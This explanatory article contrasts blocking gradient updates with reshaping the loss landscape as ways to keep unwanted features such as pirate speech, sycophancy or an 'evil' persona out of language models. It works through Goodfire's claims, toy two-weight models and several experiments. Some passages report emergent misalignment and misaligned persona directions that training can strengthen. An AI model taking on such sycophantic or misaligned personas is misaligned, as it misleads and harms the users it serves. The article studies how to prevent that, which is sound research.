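# Reshaping the loss landscape versus blocking gradient updates: how to steer training away from unwanted features

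## How training writes features into a network, and where the distinction comes from

A neural network often learns features from its training examples that its developers did not intend. A language model trained to give helpful answers may also learn to flatter, and an image classifier may come to rely on a mark that happens to sit next to the object of interest. Researchers have two broad ways of keeping such a feature out during training. They can block the update by computing the change to the network from the training data and removing the part that strengthens the feature. Or they can reshape the loss landscape by changing the data, the prompt, the network's internal computation, the reward or the loss, so that training no longer pushes toward the feature. Goodfire, a company that sells tools for inspecting and shaping neural networks, has promoted this distinction since early 2026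 and holds that blocking fails.

### What a training step does

A network is a long chain of simple numerical operations. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, and a large language model has billions of them. In the forward pass, the network turns an input into an output. For a language model, the input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and the output is a probability for every possible next token. The loss measures how bad that output was, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 for the right token gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.11.

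Backpropagation runs through the same chain in reverse, applying the chain rule of calculus at each operation. It yields the gradient: for every parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. A gradient step then moves all the parameters a little way in the opposite direction,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta),$$

where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the step size. The loss landscape is the picture behind the formula. It treats the loss as a height above a space with one dimension per parameter, and gradient descent as a walk downhill. The data and the loss function together fix the shape of the ground.

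Each layer produces an activation, a vector of numbers, for each token. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, every layer adds its result to a running vector called the residual stream. Backpropagation also gives a gradient for each activation, and the activation would have to move in the opposite direction for the loss to fall. But training can change activations only by changing the weights, as *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) points out. For a single layer that computes y = Wx, with g the gradient at y, the gradient for the weights is gxᵀ, and one gradient descent step with learning rate η shifts the layer's output on that same input by −η‖x‖²g. The activation gradient is therefore a fair guide to where a step will push a layer's output, though in a deep network all the other layers change at the same time.

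Many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions in activation space, called feature directions. The further an activation extends along one, the more strongly the concept is present. A network seems to have more feature directions than its activations have dimensions, so the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network trained to separate them. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of numbers, one per feature, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation by multiplying each feature's fixed vector by its number and adding the results. A language model can then label many of the features by reading the texts on which each one is active. A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier trained to detect one concept from the activations. It can show that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the network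 uses that information.

Most work on unwanted features concerns the training that follows pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a language model learns to predict a huge body of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on chosen responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes pairs of responses to the same prompt and raises the likelihood of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the computing resources needed for any of these methods. Engineers freeze the original weight matrices and train only a small correction to each, the product of two thin matrices.

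### Why the data do not settle what the network learns

These procedures don't specify which features a network should learn. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on networks' internals, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

One reason is underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on new data from the same source as the training data. They compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. For example, x + y = 10 has many solutions, so someone who needs x to be 3 has to add that requirement. Similarly, a pipeline that selects predictors only by their performance on data from the training source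 will return an arbitrary one of those that do equally well. D'Amour and colleagues found underspecification in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and models that predict clinical risk from health records. Networks that differed only in choices like the random seed performed equally well on the ordinary test but performed differently on tests built to probe a particular behaviour.

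In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), networks learned to classify strings of parentheses from data that fit two rules. Under one rule, a string is valid if its parentheses nest properly, and under the other, if it has as many opening parentheses as closing ones. The string "())(" has equal counts but does not nest, so it is valid only under the second rule. On a test set containing only such strings, a network that has learned nesting rejects every string, while one that has learned counting accepts them all. Training on the same data produced networks of both kinds.

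Two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still have different internal features, so we cannot infer a network's features from its outputs alone. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and returns a colour, so the picture shows its output for every input, and each hidden neuron's activity can also be viewed as an image. One network was evolved in Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search, and the other was trained by ordinary gradient descent. The evolved network built the skull from orderly, reusable parts, while the trained network spread the same regularities across disconnected, entangled pieces. The study compared two search procedures on a toy problem, so it does not show how far two ordinary training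 runs of a language model would differ.

If the loss does not break the tie, something else must. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, look for the answer in singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that covers neural networks. After n examples, and leaving out smaller terms, a solution with average loss ℓ carries a cost of

$$n\,\ell + \lambda \log n,$$

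where λ measures the solution's complexity and is smaller for solutions in broad, flat basins. Between two solutions of equal loss the simpler one wins. A simple solution u can even beat a more accurate but more complex solution v, for as long as n(ℓᵤ − ℓᵥ) is smaller than (λᵥ − λᵤ) log n. The result holds for Bayesian inference, and its extension to gradient descent is a hypothesis. But if it is even roughly right, the deciding factor is simplicity, which has no particular connection with what a designer wants.

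A network can also learn an unwanted feature because it improves performance on the training data, which D'Amour and colleagues distinguish from underspecification. Their example is a classifier of skin lesions that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Using the ink lowers the loss on those photographs, so training favors it. A small intervention may be enough to decide between two solutions with equal loss, but when the unwanted solution has the lower loss, a method for keeping it out has to either remove that advantage or counteract it at every training step.

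### Arithmetic in pirate speech

The argument over which of these works better goes back to *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay that Thomas McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, published on 5 February 2026 alongside a $150 million funding round. The essay describes a programme the company calls intentional design, which uses interpretability tools to examine a network's internals and control what the network learns from each datapoint.

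McGrath's example is a text in which a model does basic arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at arithmetic, but also teaches it to talk like a pirate all the time. The example combines both of the problems above. Pirate vocabulary lowers the loss on these texts, so the model has an incentive to learn it. How widely to use it is underspecified, because a model that always talks like a pirate fits the texts as well as one that does so only when doing arithmetic.

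To see what a text would teach, McGrath breaks its gradient down by feature:

1. Run the text through the model and record the residual-stream activation at each token. The SAE gives the activation aⱼ,ₜ of every feature j at every token t.
2. Backpropagate the loss to the same place in the residual stream, which gives a gradient vector gₜ for each token.
3. Take the inner product of gₜ with the feature's vector dⱼ. The result is large when the two line up and zero when they are at right angles.
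4. Multiply by the feature's activation at that token, then average over the T tokens of the text.

In symbols, the score of feature j is

$$s_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{j,t}\,\langle d_j, g_t\rangle .$$

Suppose a pirate feature has activations of 2 and 4 on a two-token text, and inner products of −0.3 and −0.1. Multiplying each activation by its inner product gives −0.6 and −0.4, and the score is their mean, −0.5. The feature contributes aⱼ,ₜdⱼ to the activation, so the score estimates how the loss would change if that contribution grew slightly. A negative score means the loss would fall, so a gradient step will tend to strengthen the feature.

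The affected features in McGrath's figure include the pirate and arithmetic features, along with some that nobody would have asked for, such as "encouraging and positive language" and transitional phrases beginning with "So". Because the features have verbal labels, a user could write "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate" and a program could find the matching features. McGrath also imagines giving a language model a written constitution and having it decide which of the affected features to keep for every training example.

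The scores are an imperfect guide to learning. A feature that is inactive on the text scores zero, even if later training would activate it. Feature vectors overlap, so removing one leaves some of its effect in the others it overlaps with. They can also split a single structure into separate features. In a later interview McGrath, who calls the decomposition "somewhat hacky", gave the example of the days of the week, where adjusting the feature for Monday does nothing for Tuesday.

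McGrath uses the example to support two claims. The first is that learning is at present "all-or-nothing": a trainer must either accept everything a datapoint teaches or discard the datapoint. This is true of a plain gradient step, since one datapoint yields one gradient and the step size scales all of it together, but it is too strong as a description of the field in 2026. McGrath concedes in a footnote that one could solve the pirate case by running DPO on pirate and non-pirate solutions to the same problems, or by generating arithmetic without the pirate speech. He also credits earlier methods that select what a network learns, including gradient routing, which lets chosen data update only chosen parts of the network. His own contribution is the prospect of selecting what to learn from each example, inside the training loop and without extra data.

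McGrath's other claim is that the obvious way of selecting, projecting the pirate directions out of the gradient, fails because the model "routes around the projection". McGrath qualifies this slightly in a footnote, writing that projection will "eventually" fail as the model finds a new way to express the concept. The essay includes no experiment on this. Grant and colleagues, in a study from Goodfire and the research programme MATS, later found that deleting one trait's component from the activation gradient barely changed how much of the trait a model acquired (89.6 on a 100-point scale, against 90.0). *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that projection out of the weight gradient had no effect.

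### "Not block the updates"

McGrath explained the reasoning in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with him and Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, that The Cognitive Revolution released on 5 March 2026. He said that a model has components that support pirate speech at many depths, so if a trainer projects the gradient out at a middle layer, training will use a later component. Backpropagation carries the gradient from the output back toward the input, so an edit at a middle layer changes the signal only for the weights before it. The later layers still receive the full gradient toward pirate speech. Because pirate words still lower the loss, each further example pushes the model toward them again.

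Balsam drew the distinction while discussing with the host, Nathan Labenz, how to stop preference training from making a model sycophantic. Labenz summarised Goodfire's approach as telling an agent to block the updates that strengthen a please-the-user feature. Balsam corrected him, saying "it's not block the updates." He said the aim was to reshape the landscape so that the gradient no longer points toward those representations. He compared interpretability to a map of the loss landscape, where only some valleys hold behaviour that people want.

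The two men took their examples from outside the company. Inoculation prompting asks for the unwanted trait in the prompt during training, then drops that prompt afterwards. Preventative steering adds a vector for the trait to the activations during training, then removes it. According to McGrath, in both cases something other than the weights already accounts for the trait in the data, so the weights learn less of it. He also saw a shortcoming in inoculation prompting, which puts the same prompt before every example, even those unrelated to the trait. The gradient decomposition was meant to identify which examples involve the trait, so that a trainer could intervene only where needed.

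Both the idea and the vocabulary had precedents. A year earlier, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues had described fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback as attempts to alter the loss landscape through the data. Goodfire also did not keep the two categories fully separate. McGrath's essay speaks of removing "the model changes corresponding to pirate-style behaviour", which sounds much like blocking. In the interview, Balsam loosely compared the approach to selectively freezing circuits, which also leaves the loss unchanged. Gradient routing, which the essay lists among its inspirations, works by masking gradients. McGrath also reports ways of modifying gradient flow that training "has not routed around in our experiments so far", and he classes these as not fighting backpropagation. If those results hold, some interventions on the gradient do survive training, and the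 rule against blocking should be stated more narrowly than it is in the slogan.

It is hard to say how much narrower, because the essay does not publish the selection algorithm. After dismissing projection, McGrath writes only that "there are algorithms that allow this". When pressed in the interview about what Goodfire publishes, he gave commercial and safety reasons for being "more cagey than is natural or comfortable for me as a scientist". On the commercial side, Balsam said that the company's deals with customers start in the seven-figure range. On safety, McGrath said that the work might turn out to be dangerous, and that a group that has published everything except the final, alarming result has left itself no way to back out. *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a more specific worry with the company, that training against an interpretability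 tool may eventually ruin the tool. McGrath and Balsam both advised against using the techniques on frontier models for now, and Balsam would not recommend them for making a model less deceptive.

Goodfire has since published *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, June 2026), which describes four ways to keep a model from learning a concept during preference training: filtering the data, inoculation prompting, steering the activations and subtracting a concept score from the reward. The company is building these techniques into Silico, its commercial platform for model design. They act on the data, the prompt, the forward pass or the reward, and none of them uses the method proposed in the pirate example, which was to pick entries from the gradient of a single datapoint.

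## Changing the objective and changing the update: definitions and a worked example

Goodfire uses both of its terms loosely, but the formula for a training step gives each an exact meaning. Reshaping the landscape replaces the loss L with a different loss L′ and takes an ordinary step on that. Blocking the update computes the gradient of L and multiplies it by a matrix M that deletes part of it:

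$$\begin{aligned}
\text{ordinary:}\quad & \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)\\
\text{reshaped:}\quad & \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L'(\theta)\\
\text{blocked:}\quad & \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,M\,\nabla L(\theta)
\end{aligned}$$

Changing the data, the prompt or the forward pass also turns L into L′, because the same parameters then give a different loss. M is usually a mask or a projection. A mask is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros, which keeps the gradient for some parameters and sets it to zero for others. A projection such as I − vvᵀ, where v is a unit vector, removes only the gradient's component along v.

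### Where each kind of training comes to rest

Ordinary training stops where ∇L = 0. Reshaped training stops where ∇L′ = 0, and L may still be steep there. Blocked training stops where M∇L = 0, which includes every point where ordinary training stops, as well as points where M deletes all of the remaining gradient. So if a network that has fully learned the unwanted feature is at a minimum of L, blocked training would not change it either.

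When M is a constant mask or orthogonal projection, the blocked step turns out to be ordinary descent on a slice of the same landscape. Let B be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular vectors of length one spanning the directions that M keeps, so that M = BBᵀ. Every step lies in those directions, so the parameters always have the form θ₀ + Bz, where θ₀ is the starting point and z is a shorter vector of coordinates. Define the loss on the slice as ℓ(z) = L(θ₀ + Bz). By the chain rule its gradient is Bᵀ∇L, and an ordinary step on ℓ therefore moves θ by

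$$B\,(-\eta\,B^{\top}\nabla L) = -\eta\,M\,\nabla L ,$$

which is the blocked step. Blocking of this kind leaves the height of the ground unchanged and only restricts where the walk can go. If the slice contains low points at which the network has the unwanted feature, descent can still find them. Removing a million directions from a network with a billion parameters leaves 999 million to search.

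The equivalence holds for plain gradient descent. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales each parameter's gradient separately. A zero stays zero when rescaled, so masked entries stay masked, but a projected gradient may regain a component along the removed direction v. For example, if v is (1, 1)/√2, the projected gradient (1, −1) has no component along v. If the optimiser halves the second entry, the result is (1, −0.5), which has a component of about 0.35 along v. Keeping the update free of v requires projecting the final update as well as the gradient.

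The mask also has to stay the same throughout training. In *On Surprising Effectiveness of Masking Updates in Adaptive Optimizers*, Joo, Xia and colleagues (2026) drew masks at random during language model pretraining and got lower loss than with several recent optimisers. Random masks don't confine learning to a fixed set of parameters, because every parameter is updated at some point. According to their analysis, the randomness steers training away from sharply curved regions of the loss landscape. The method sets some updates to zero, as blocking a feature does, but the two have little else in common.

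### Deleting a direction at an activation

Feature directions belong to activation space, so it is natural to delete them from the gradient at an activation. This differs from projecting the parameter gradient. Let h be the activation at some layer, g the loss gradient at h, and P = I − vvᵀ the projection that removes the feature direction v. Let J be the Jacobian of h, the matrix of rates at which each entry of h changes with each earlier parameter. Backpropagation normally gives those parameters the gradient Jᵀg. With the deletion they receive JᵀPg, while the parameters in later layers still receive their full gradient. Because J depends on the weights and changes at every step, the procedure can't be described by a constant M, and the path doesn't stay in a fixed slice.

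The deletion does not even guarantee that h stays put along v. To first order, as Grant and colleagues show in an appendix, a step changes the activation by −ηJJᵀg plus similar terms from the other tokens in the sequence. With the projection in place, the main term becomes

$$\Delta h \approx -\eta\,JJ^{\top}P g .$$

For the single linear layer described earlier, JJᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix, so the step doesn't move h along v. In a deeper network, a gradient along one direction generally moves h along others too. Suppose h has two entries, v is the first axis, JJᵀ has ones on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, and the projected gradient is (0, −2). The step moves h by η(1, 2), so h still moves along v, half as far as it moves along the second axis.

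The resulting training may also have no objective. The mixed second derivatives of a smooth function are the same in either order, so a field of updates can be a gradient only if its Jacobian, the matrix of its derivatives, is symmetric. *Give Me a Brake!* (2026), a paper on energy-based generative models, states that a smooth field on the whole parameter space is a gradient if and only if its Jacobian is symmetric everywhere.

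A network with three weights can fail it. An early weight a sets two activations, h₁ = h₂ = a, and two later weights read them, giving the output y = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂. The target is 1, the loss is ½(y − 1)², and r = y − 1 is the error. Now delete the gradient at h₁. In gradient flow, the limit of very small steps, the weights move at the rates

$$\dot a = -r\,w_2,\qquad \dot w_1 = -r\,a,\qquad \dot w_2 = -r\,a ,$$

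where ordinary training would have moved a at the rate −r(w₁ + w₂). The derivative of a's rate with respect to w₁ is −aw₂, and the derivative of w₁'s rate with respect to a is −r − a(w₁ + w₂). At a = 0.5, w₁ = −3 and w₂ = 1 these come to −0.5 and 3, so the flow is not the gradient of anything. The loss also behaves in a way that descent would never allow. From the same starting point the output is −1 and the loss is 2. Raising a makes the output worse, because w₁ is strongly negative, but the deletion hides that fact from a. So a rises, and the loss climbs to about 2.78 before the later weights catch up and bring it to zero.

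*Give Me a Brake!* points out that a field can fail the symmetry test, because its Jacobian is asymmetric, and still lower some function everywhere, even though it is not that function's gradient. For example, with a constant mask, M∇L usually fails the test over all the parameters but passes it within the slice, and L never rises under it. In the three-weight network, the loss does rise, so the update is not lowering L, but it could still be lowering some other function.

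The same situation arises when generative models are trained with a stop-gradient, which treats some quantity as a constant during backpropagation. *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* (2026) proves that the updates from four such training losses are not the gradient of any twice-differentiable function. *Flow Map Learning via Nongradient Vector Flow* (2026) concludes that one then has to study where the updates are zero, since there may be no minimum.

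Training without an objective can work well, but the designer loses the usual argument about where training will end. In *Same Loss, Different Gradients*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers in which a numerical shortcut gave the optimiser a gradient that was not the gradient of the loss. They trained two copies from the same state, one with the faulty gradient and one with the correct gradient of the same computed loss. The starting losses agreed to the last bit, but the parameters drifted apart over 1,000 updates. Final accuracy hardly differed, at 92.04% with the faulty gradient and 92.12% with the correct one, on a version of the CIFAR-10 image set with mildly unequal classes.

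### A trait with two weights

The difference between blocking and reshaping can be seen in a model small enough to solve by hand. Let b be how strongly an early layer writes a trait into the activations, and u how strongly a later layer reads it. The trait's strength in the output is s = ub. The training data show the trait at full strength, so the target is 1 and the loss is ½(s − 1)². Training starts at u = 1 and b = 0.2, where s = 0.2 and the loss is 0.32.

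To cover several treatments at once, suppose that during training someone adds a constant ε to b and removes it afterwards. This is preventative steering reduced to one dimension. Write c = b + ε for the activation that the later layer sees. In gradient flow

$$\dot u = (1-uc)\,c,\qquad \dot c = (1-uc)\,u .$$

Multiplying the first equation by u and the second by c gives the same right-hand side, so u² − c² = u² − (b + ε)² never changes. Its value K is fixed by the start: K = 1 − (0.2 + ε)². Training stops when uc = 1, and putting c = 1/u into the conserved quantity gives

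$$u^2 = \frac{K+\sqrt{K^2+4}}{2},\qquad s = u\,(c-\varepsilon) = 1-\varepsilon u ,$$

where s is the trait's strength once the added ε is gone. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) uses the same conserved quantity, without the ε, to work out which of the many minima a two-weight network reaches. Real training takes steps of finite size, which slowly erode the conserved quantity, as *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) discusses. Here a step of size η shrinks it by the fraction η²(1 − uc)². With η = 0.1 and no ε, the first step changes it by 0.64%, so gradient flow is a fair guide.

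Without treatment, ε is 0 and K is 0.96. Training ends at u = 1.26 and b = 0.79, and s reaches 1. Training has strengthened both the writing and the reading of the trait.

Blocking b means setting its gradient to zero. The weight u still has a gradient, (s − 1)b, so training changes u until ub = 1. Since b stays at 0.2, u reaches 5. The model still learns the trait in full, through a readout five times as strong as at the start. The blocked run is much slower because u's gradient is proportional to b, which is small. Untreated training closes half of the gap between s and its target in 0.54 units of time, while the blocked run takes 17.3. Anyone who stopped both runs at time 0.54 would find s at 0.6 in the untreated run and 0.22 in the blocked run, and might well conclude, wrongly, that blocking prevents the trait.

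Suppose the engineer notices the growing readout and freezes u as well. If the network has no other way to produce the trait, s stays at 0.2. But suppose it also has a path B, which starts with the same weights as the frozen path A, 1 and 0.2. The output is now the sum of the two paths' products and starts at 0.4. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, gives the equations for two such paths. Each weight changes at a rate equal to the other weight in its path times the error, which both paths share. With A frozen, only B can reduce that error, so B grows until it contributes 0.8, with weights of 1.19 and 0.67, and the output reaches 1. Without the freeze, each path would have contributed 0.5.

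How soon path B takes over depends on how large its weights already are. Starting from weights of 1 and 0.2, it reaches half of its final contribution in 0.36 units of time. Starting from 0.01 and 0.01, it takes 5.6 units. If both weights are zero, it never grows, because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. In arguing against projection, McGrath assumes that the network already has many partly formed alternatives. That is plausible for pirate speech in a large language model, but it may not hold for every feature.

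Adding ε changes the outcome differently. With ε = 0.8, the later layer receives c = 1 and the output matches the target before training begins. The gradient is zero for both weights, so neither changes, and s is still 0.2 after ε is removed. With ε = 0.4, the addition covers only half of the shortfall. K is 0.64, u rises to 1.17 and b to 0.45, and the trait ends at s = 0.53. With ε = 1.8, the output starts training at 2, twice the target, so the gradient reduces the trait. K is −3, b falls to 0.02, and s ends at 0.01.

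| Treatment during training | Loss reduction on offer at the start for more of the trait | u at the end | b at the end | Trait s after the treatment ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 1.26 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Gradient of b set to zero | 0.32 | 5.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Path A frozen, path B trained | 0.18 | 1.00 (A), 1.19 (B) | 0.20 (A), 0.67 (B) | 1.00 |
| ε = 0.4 added to b | 0.08 | 1.17 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
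| ε = 0.8 added to b | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| ε = 1.8 added to b | 0 (0.50 for less of it) | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The largest dose nearly eliminates the trait, but it also lowers u from 1 to 0.55. If the later layer used the same weight to read something useful, that useful signal would come out at little more than half strength. And s never goes below about 0.01, however large ε becomes, because a very large ε mainly shrinks the readout. Whether language models follow the same pattern has to be measured. Grant and colleagues have done some of these measurements, and their results are less tidy than those of the two-weight model.

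The protection also lasts only as long as the treatment. At the end of the run with ε = 0.8, the original loss is still 0.32 and its gradient still points toward the trait. Another round of training on the same data without ε would take s to 1. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Balsam said that inoculation prompting and preventative steering change the landscape "in a way that's durable". The change lasts from one example to the next within a training run, but removing the vector or the prompt restores the original landscape.

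### Cases that test the definitions

Based on the toy model, we can measure the incentive by how much the loss being trained on would fall if the trait's strength moved to its best value and everything else stayed the same. The incentive is 0.32 in the untreated run and stays at that value under blocking, while a well-chosen ε reduces it to zero. Several common techniques are exceptions to the pattern that changing the loss removes the incentive and changing the update does not.

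Freezing layers is the simplest case to classify. Training a new output layer on top of a frozen network applies a constant mask, so by the formula it is blocking, although nobody objects to it as a fight against gradient descent. It works when the trainable part cannot express the unwanted feature, as in the two-weight model with a single path and both weights frozen. Balsam's frozen circuits are also blocking. So is the menu of gradient components in McGrath's pirate example, if read literally as a choice of which components to apply, because removing a component from the menu leaves the loss on pirate text unchanged. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* reads the menu this way but expresses uncertainty about whether this makes a difference.

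Weight decay changes the loss, although it looks like an edit to the update. At every step it shrinks each parameter by a small fraction, subtracting ηλθ in addition to the usual gradient term, where λ sets the strength. Since λθ is the gradient of ½λ‖θ‖², plain gradient descent with weight decay is ordinary descent on L plus that penalty. In the two-weight model, u and b move toward equality and the trait settles at s = 1 − λ for any λ below 1, so a decay of 0.1 leaves the trait at 0.9. The landscape has changed, but the trait still lowers the loss almost as much as before, and any weakening applies equally to every useful feature.

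Ablating a trait in the forward pass raises the loss and strengthens the incentive to learn the trait, because it removes part of what the data call for, whereas steering toward the trait supplies it. Suppose we delete path A's contribution to the output during training in the earlier example. The output drops from 0.4 to 0.2, and the loss rises from 0.18 to 0.32. Path A receives no gradient because it no longer affects the output, and B grows until it supplies the whole trait. If the engineer keeps the ablation after training, s is 1. If the engineer removes it, A's old contribution returns and s is 1.2, which is above the level in the data. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, Goodfire, 2026) proves that in a two-layer linear network this rebuilding starts with the first training step. In practice, an ablation may still hold if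 no other path is ready to supply the trait or if training is short.

Penalising a feature is the most important of these cases because it is the most direct way to put a preference into the loss. Fel and colleagues start with a constraint that training should pick a network that does the task well and whose violation ω of some rule stays below a tolerance. In practice, they minimise the task loss plus λω, and they note that a finite λ might not enforce the rule exactly.

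In the two-weight model, the effect of a penalty depends heavily on what it measures. A penalty of ½λs² on the trait in the output moves the resting point to s = 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.5 for λ = 1 and 0.1 for λ = 9. This is a compromise, because the data loss is still lowest at s = 1. A penalty of ½λb² on the internal feature alone gives a worse result, because training can shrink b while enlarging u. The total loss approaches zero as b goes to zero, u grows without limit and s goes to 1. This happens for every finite λ, though slowly. With λ = 10, s takes about 23 units of time to reach 0.5. An infinite λ would hold b at zero, so u would have no gradient either. The penalty would then have exactly the same effect as ablating b, including leaving the whole shortfall for any path B to make up. Fel and colleagues likewise treat projection as the limit of a very strong penalty.

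Goodfire's examples of what to avoid include a penalty. The company had trained a language model to hallucinate less by using a probe's score as a reward in reinforcement learning. When Labenz asked what a version that fought backpropagation would have looked like, McGrath said it would backpropagate through the probe. That would add a term to the loss and so change the landscape. He still counts it as fighting backpropagation, which makes sense only if the distinction depends on the incentive. Fel and colleagues explain circumvention similarly, writing that the objective constrains one region of the representation "while the task continues to reward the concept".

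An edit to the update can also reverse part of the gradient instead of deleting it. Grant and colleagues tried a rule that reverses the gradient's component along a trait direction whenever that component would strengthen the trait. They applied it at every layer of a language model during one pass (epoch) through data written in an "evil" persona. The model scored 0.5 out of 100 for the persona, compared with 90.0 after ordinary training. When they applied the rule for longer, the activations moved far along the trait direction and the model's text became incoherent.

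The two-weight model gives some idea of why. Under this rule, b falls steadily and s drops through zero to −0.52. Then u also changes sign, and s climbs back to 1, with u = −0.78 and b = −1.28. The network ends up producing the trait from the opposite of the original feature. If the engineer instead reverses b's gradient at every step, u² + b² stays constant and the two weights circle zero forever at a distance of 1.02. No function can decrease all the way around a closed loop, so these updates do not perform descent on any function. The rule leaves L and the incentive unchanged, but it applies a counter-pressure that simple deletion lacks, which can be enough over a short run.

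### Whether the loss changed, and whether the incentive went

These cases raise two separate questions about any method. The first is whether it changes L, which determines the mathematics for working out where training can stop and whether it descends any function. The second is whether the network would still gain from the unwanted feature, which determines whether the method has to withstand steady pressure toward it. Weight decay, ablation and penalties all change the loss but leave that pressure in place. Changing the data can remove it. For example, mixing in nine examples without the trait for every example with it moves the minimum of the two-weight model from s = 1 to s = 0.1, and there is no pressure toward a stronger trait beyond that point.

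The incentive to learn an unwanted feature also depends on what else the network could learn. In the example of the frozen path A, path B carried the same trait, so its growth was a failure. Suppose instead that A carries a shortcut and B carries the feature the designer wants, and that either one fits the training data perfectly, like the counting and nesting rules for parentheses. Freezing A then makes B grow by the same arithmetic, but this time that is the intended outcome. Once B has learned the task, the shortcut can't reduce the loss any further, so the incentive to learn it disappears. Blocking can therefore suit an underspecified problem. But a feature like the surgical ink lowers the loss further than anything else can, so the incentive to learn it remains however well B learns the task.

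A mask can remove an incentive without changing L. Suppose A and B both carry the unwanted trait again, but the engineer freezes B and trains A. Path A grows until it contributes 0.8, which brings the output to 1 and the shared error to zero. If the engineer then lifts the mask, B still has no gradient because there is no error left to correct. Deleting A after training leaves s at 0.2. The numbers are the same as when freezing A failed, with the paths exchanged, but the trait now sits in the part of the network that the engineer intended to delete, which is the arrangement gradient routing depends on.

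## Removing a direction from the gradient or from the activations

In the two-weight model, the engineer knew which weight wrote the trait and which weight read it. A language model's weights aren't labeled this way, so engineers usually start from a feature direction. They can delete that direction from the gradient during the backward pass (gradient projection) or from the activations during the forward pass. Deleting it from the activations also deletes it from the gradient, because backpropagation runs through the same deletion, but the two edits have given very different results in experiments.

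### Gradient projection step by step

To project a trait out of the gradient at one layer, an engineer does the following:

1. Collect responses that show the trait and responses that show its opposite. Average the layer's activations over each set and subtract one mean from the other. The difference is the trait's persona vector, and dividing it by its length gives a unit vector v.
2. Run a batch of training text forward as usual. The loss is the same as in ordinary training.
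3. Backpropagate from the output to the layer. For each token this gives a descent vector g, which is the activation gradient with its sign reversed.
4. Compute the component s = g·v and replace g with g − sv.
5. Continue backpropagating with the edited vector, then let the optimiser update the weights.

If v = (0.6, 0.8) and g = (2, 1), the component of g along v is s = 2, and subtracting sv from g leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to v.

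Suppose the layer ends in a matrix W that adds Wx to the residual stream. Under plain gradient descent, W changes by η(g − sv)xᵀ, and every column of that change is perpendicular to v. So the update can't increase the amount of v that W adds for the same x. Another version of the method leaves the backward pass unchanged and projects v out of the weight gradient gxᵀ just before the update. This gives the same update to W, but earlier layers receive the unedited gradient.

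Neither version restricts the later matrices that take the activation h as input. The gradient of such a matrix is proportional to hᵀ, and h still contains v whenever the text expresses the trait. So the projection stops training from changing how the model writes the trait at one place, but training can still change how later matrices read it.

### How a trait can return

How later layers read a representation matters because a pretrained language model already represents many of the traits that fine-tuning might strengthen. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow bad data such as code with security holes. In Qwen2.5-32B, a classifier could detect the misaligned persona before any post-training, scoring about 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is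 perfect. When such a representation exists, training can leave it unchanged and make later layers act on it.

Gradient projection is weakest in this situation. The gradient at a layer depends on how later layers use its output. If they do not yet turn v into behaviour, the gradient has almost no component along v, so the projection removes almost nothing in the first steps. Meanwhile, the later layers learn to use v, and by the time the gradient points along v, the model has already acquired some of the trait.

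The trait can also return through another direction in the same layer. Drake and Eberstadt estimated a persona direction from each of four kinds of harmful data: insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports. After correcting for variation that most activations share, the code and medical directions had a cosine of 0.27, and the other five pairs had cosines between 0.03 and 0.12. Estimates of the code direction from separate training runs agreed far better, with cosines of 0.75 to 0.84. In a model trained on bad medical advice, deleting the model's own persona direction at inference cut misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, while deleting the code direction did not reduce them. Projecting out one persona may therefore leave a closely related one untouched.

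*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found more sharing than this. It built its directions differently, by having Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical text attributed to a reckless or a careful author. It kept four directions for each subject. The overlap between subjects was 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 657 times what would be expected by chance. The two papers use different models and different corrections, so their figures do not conflict outright. Both papers' results make it unlikely that a single vector captures the persona.

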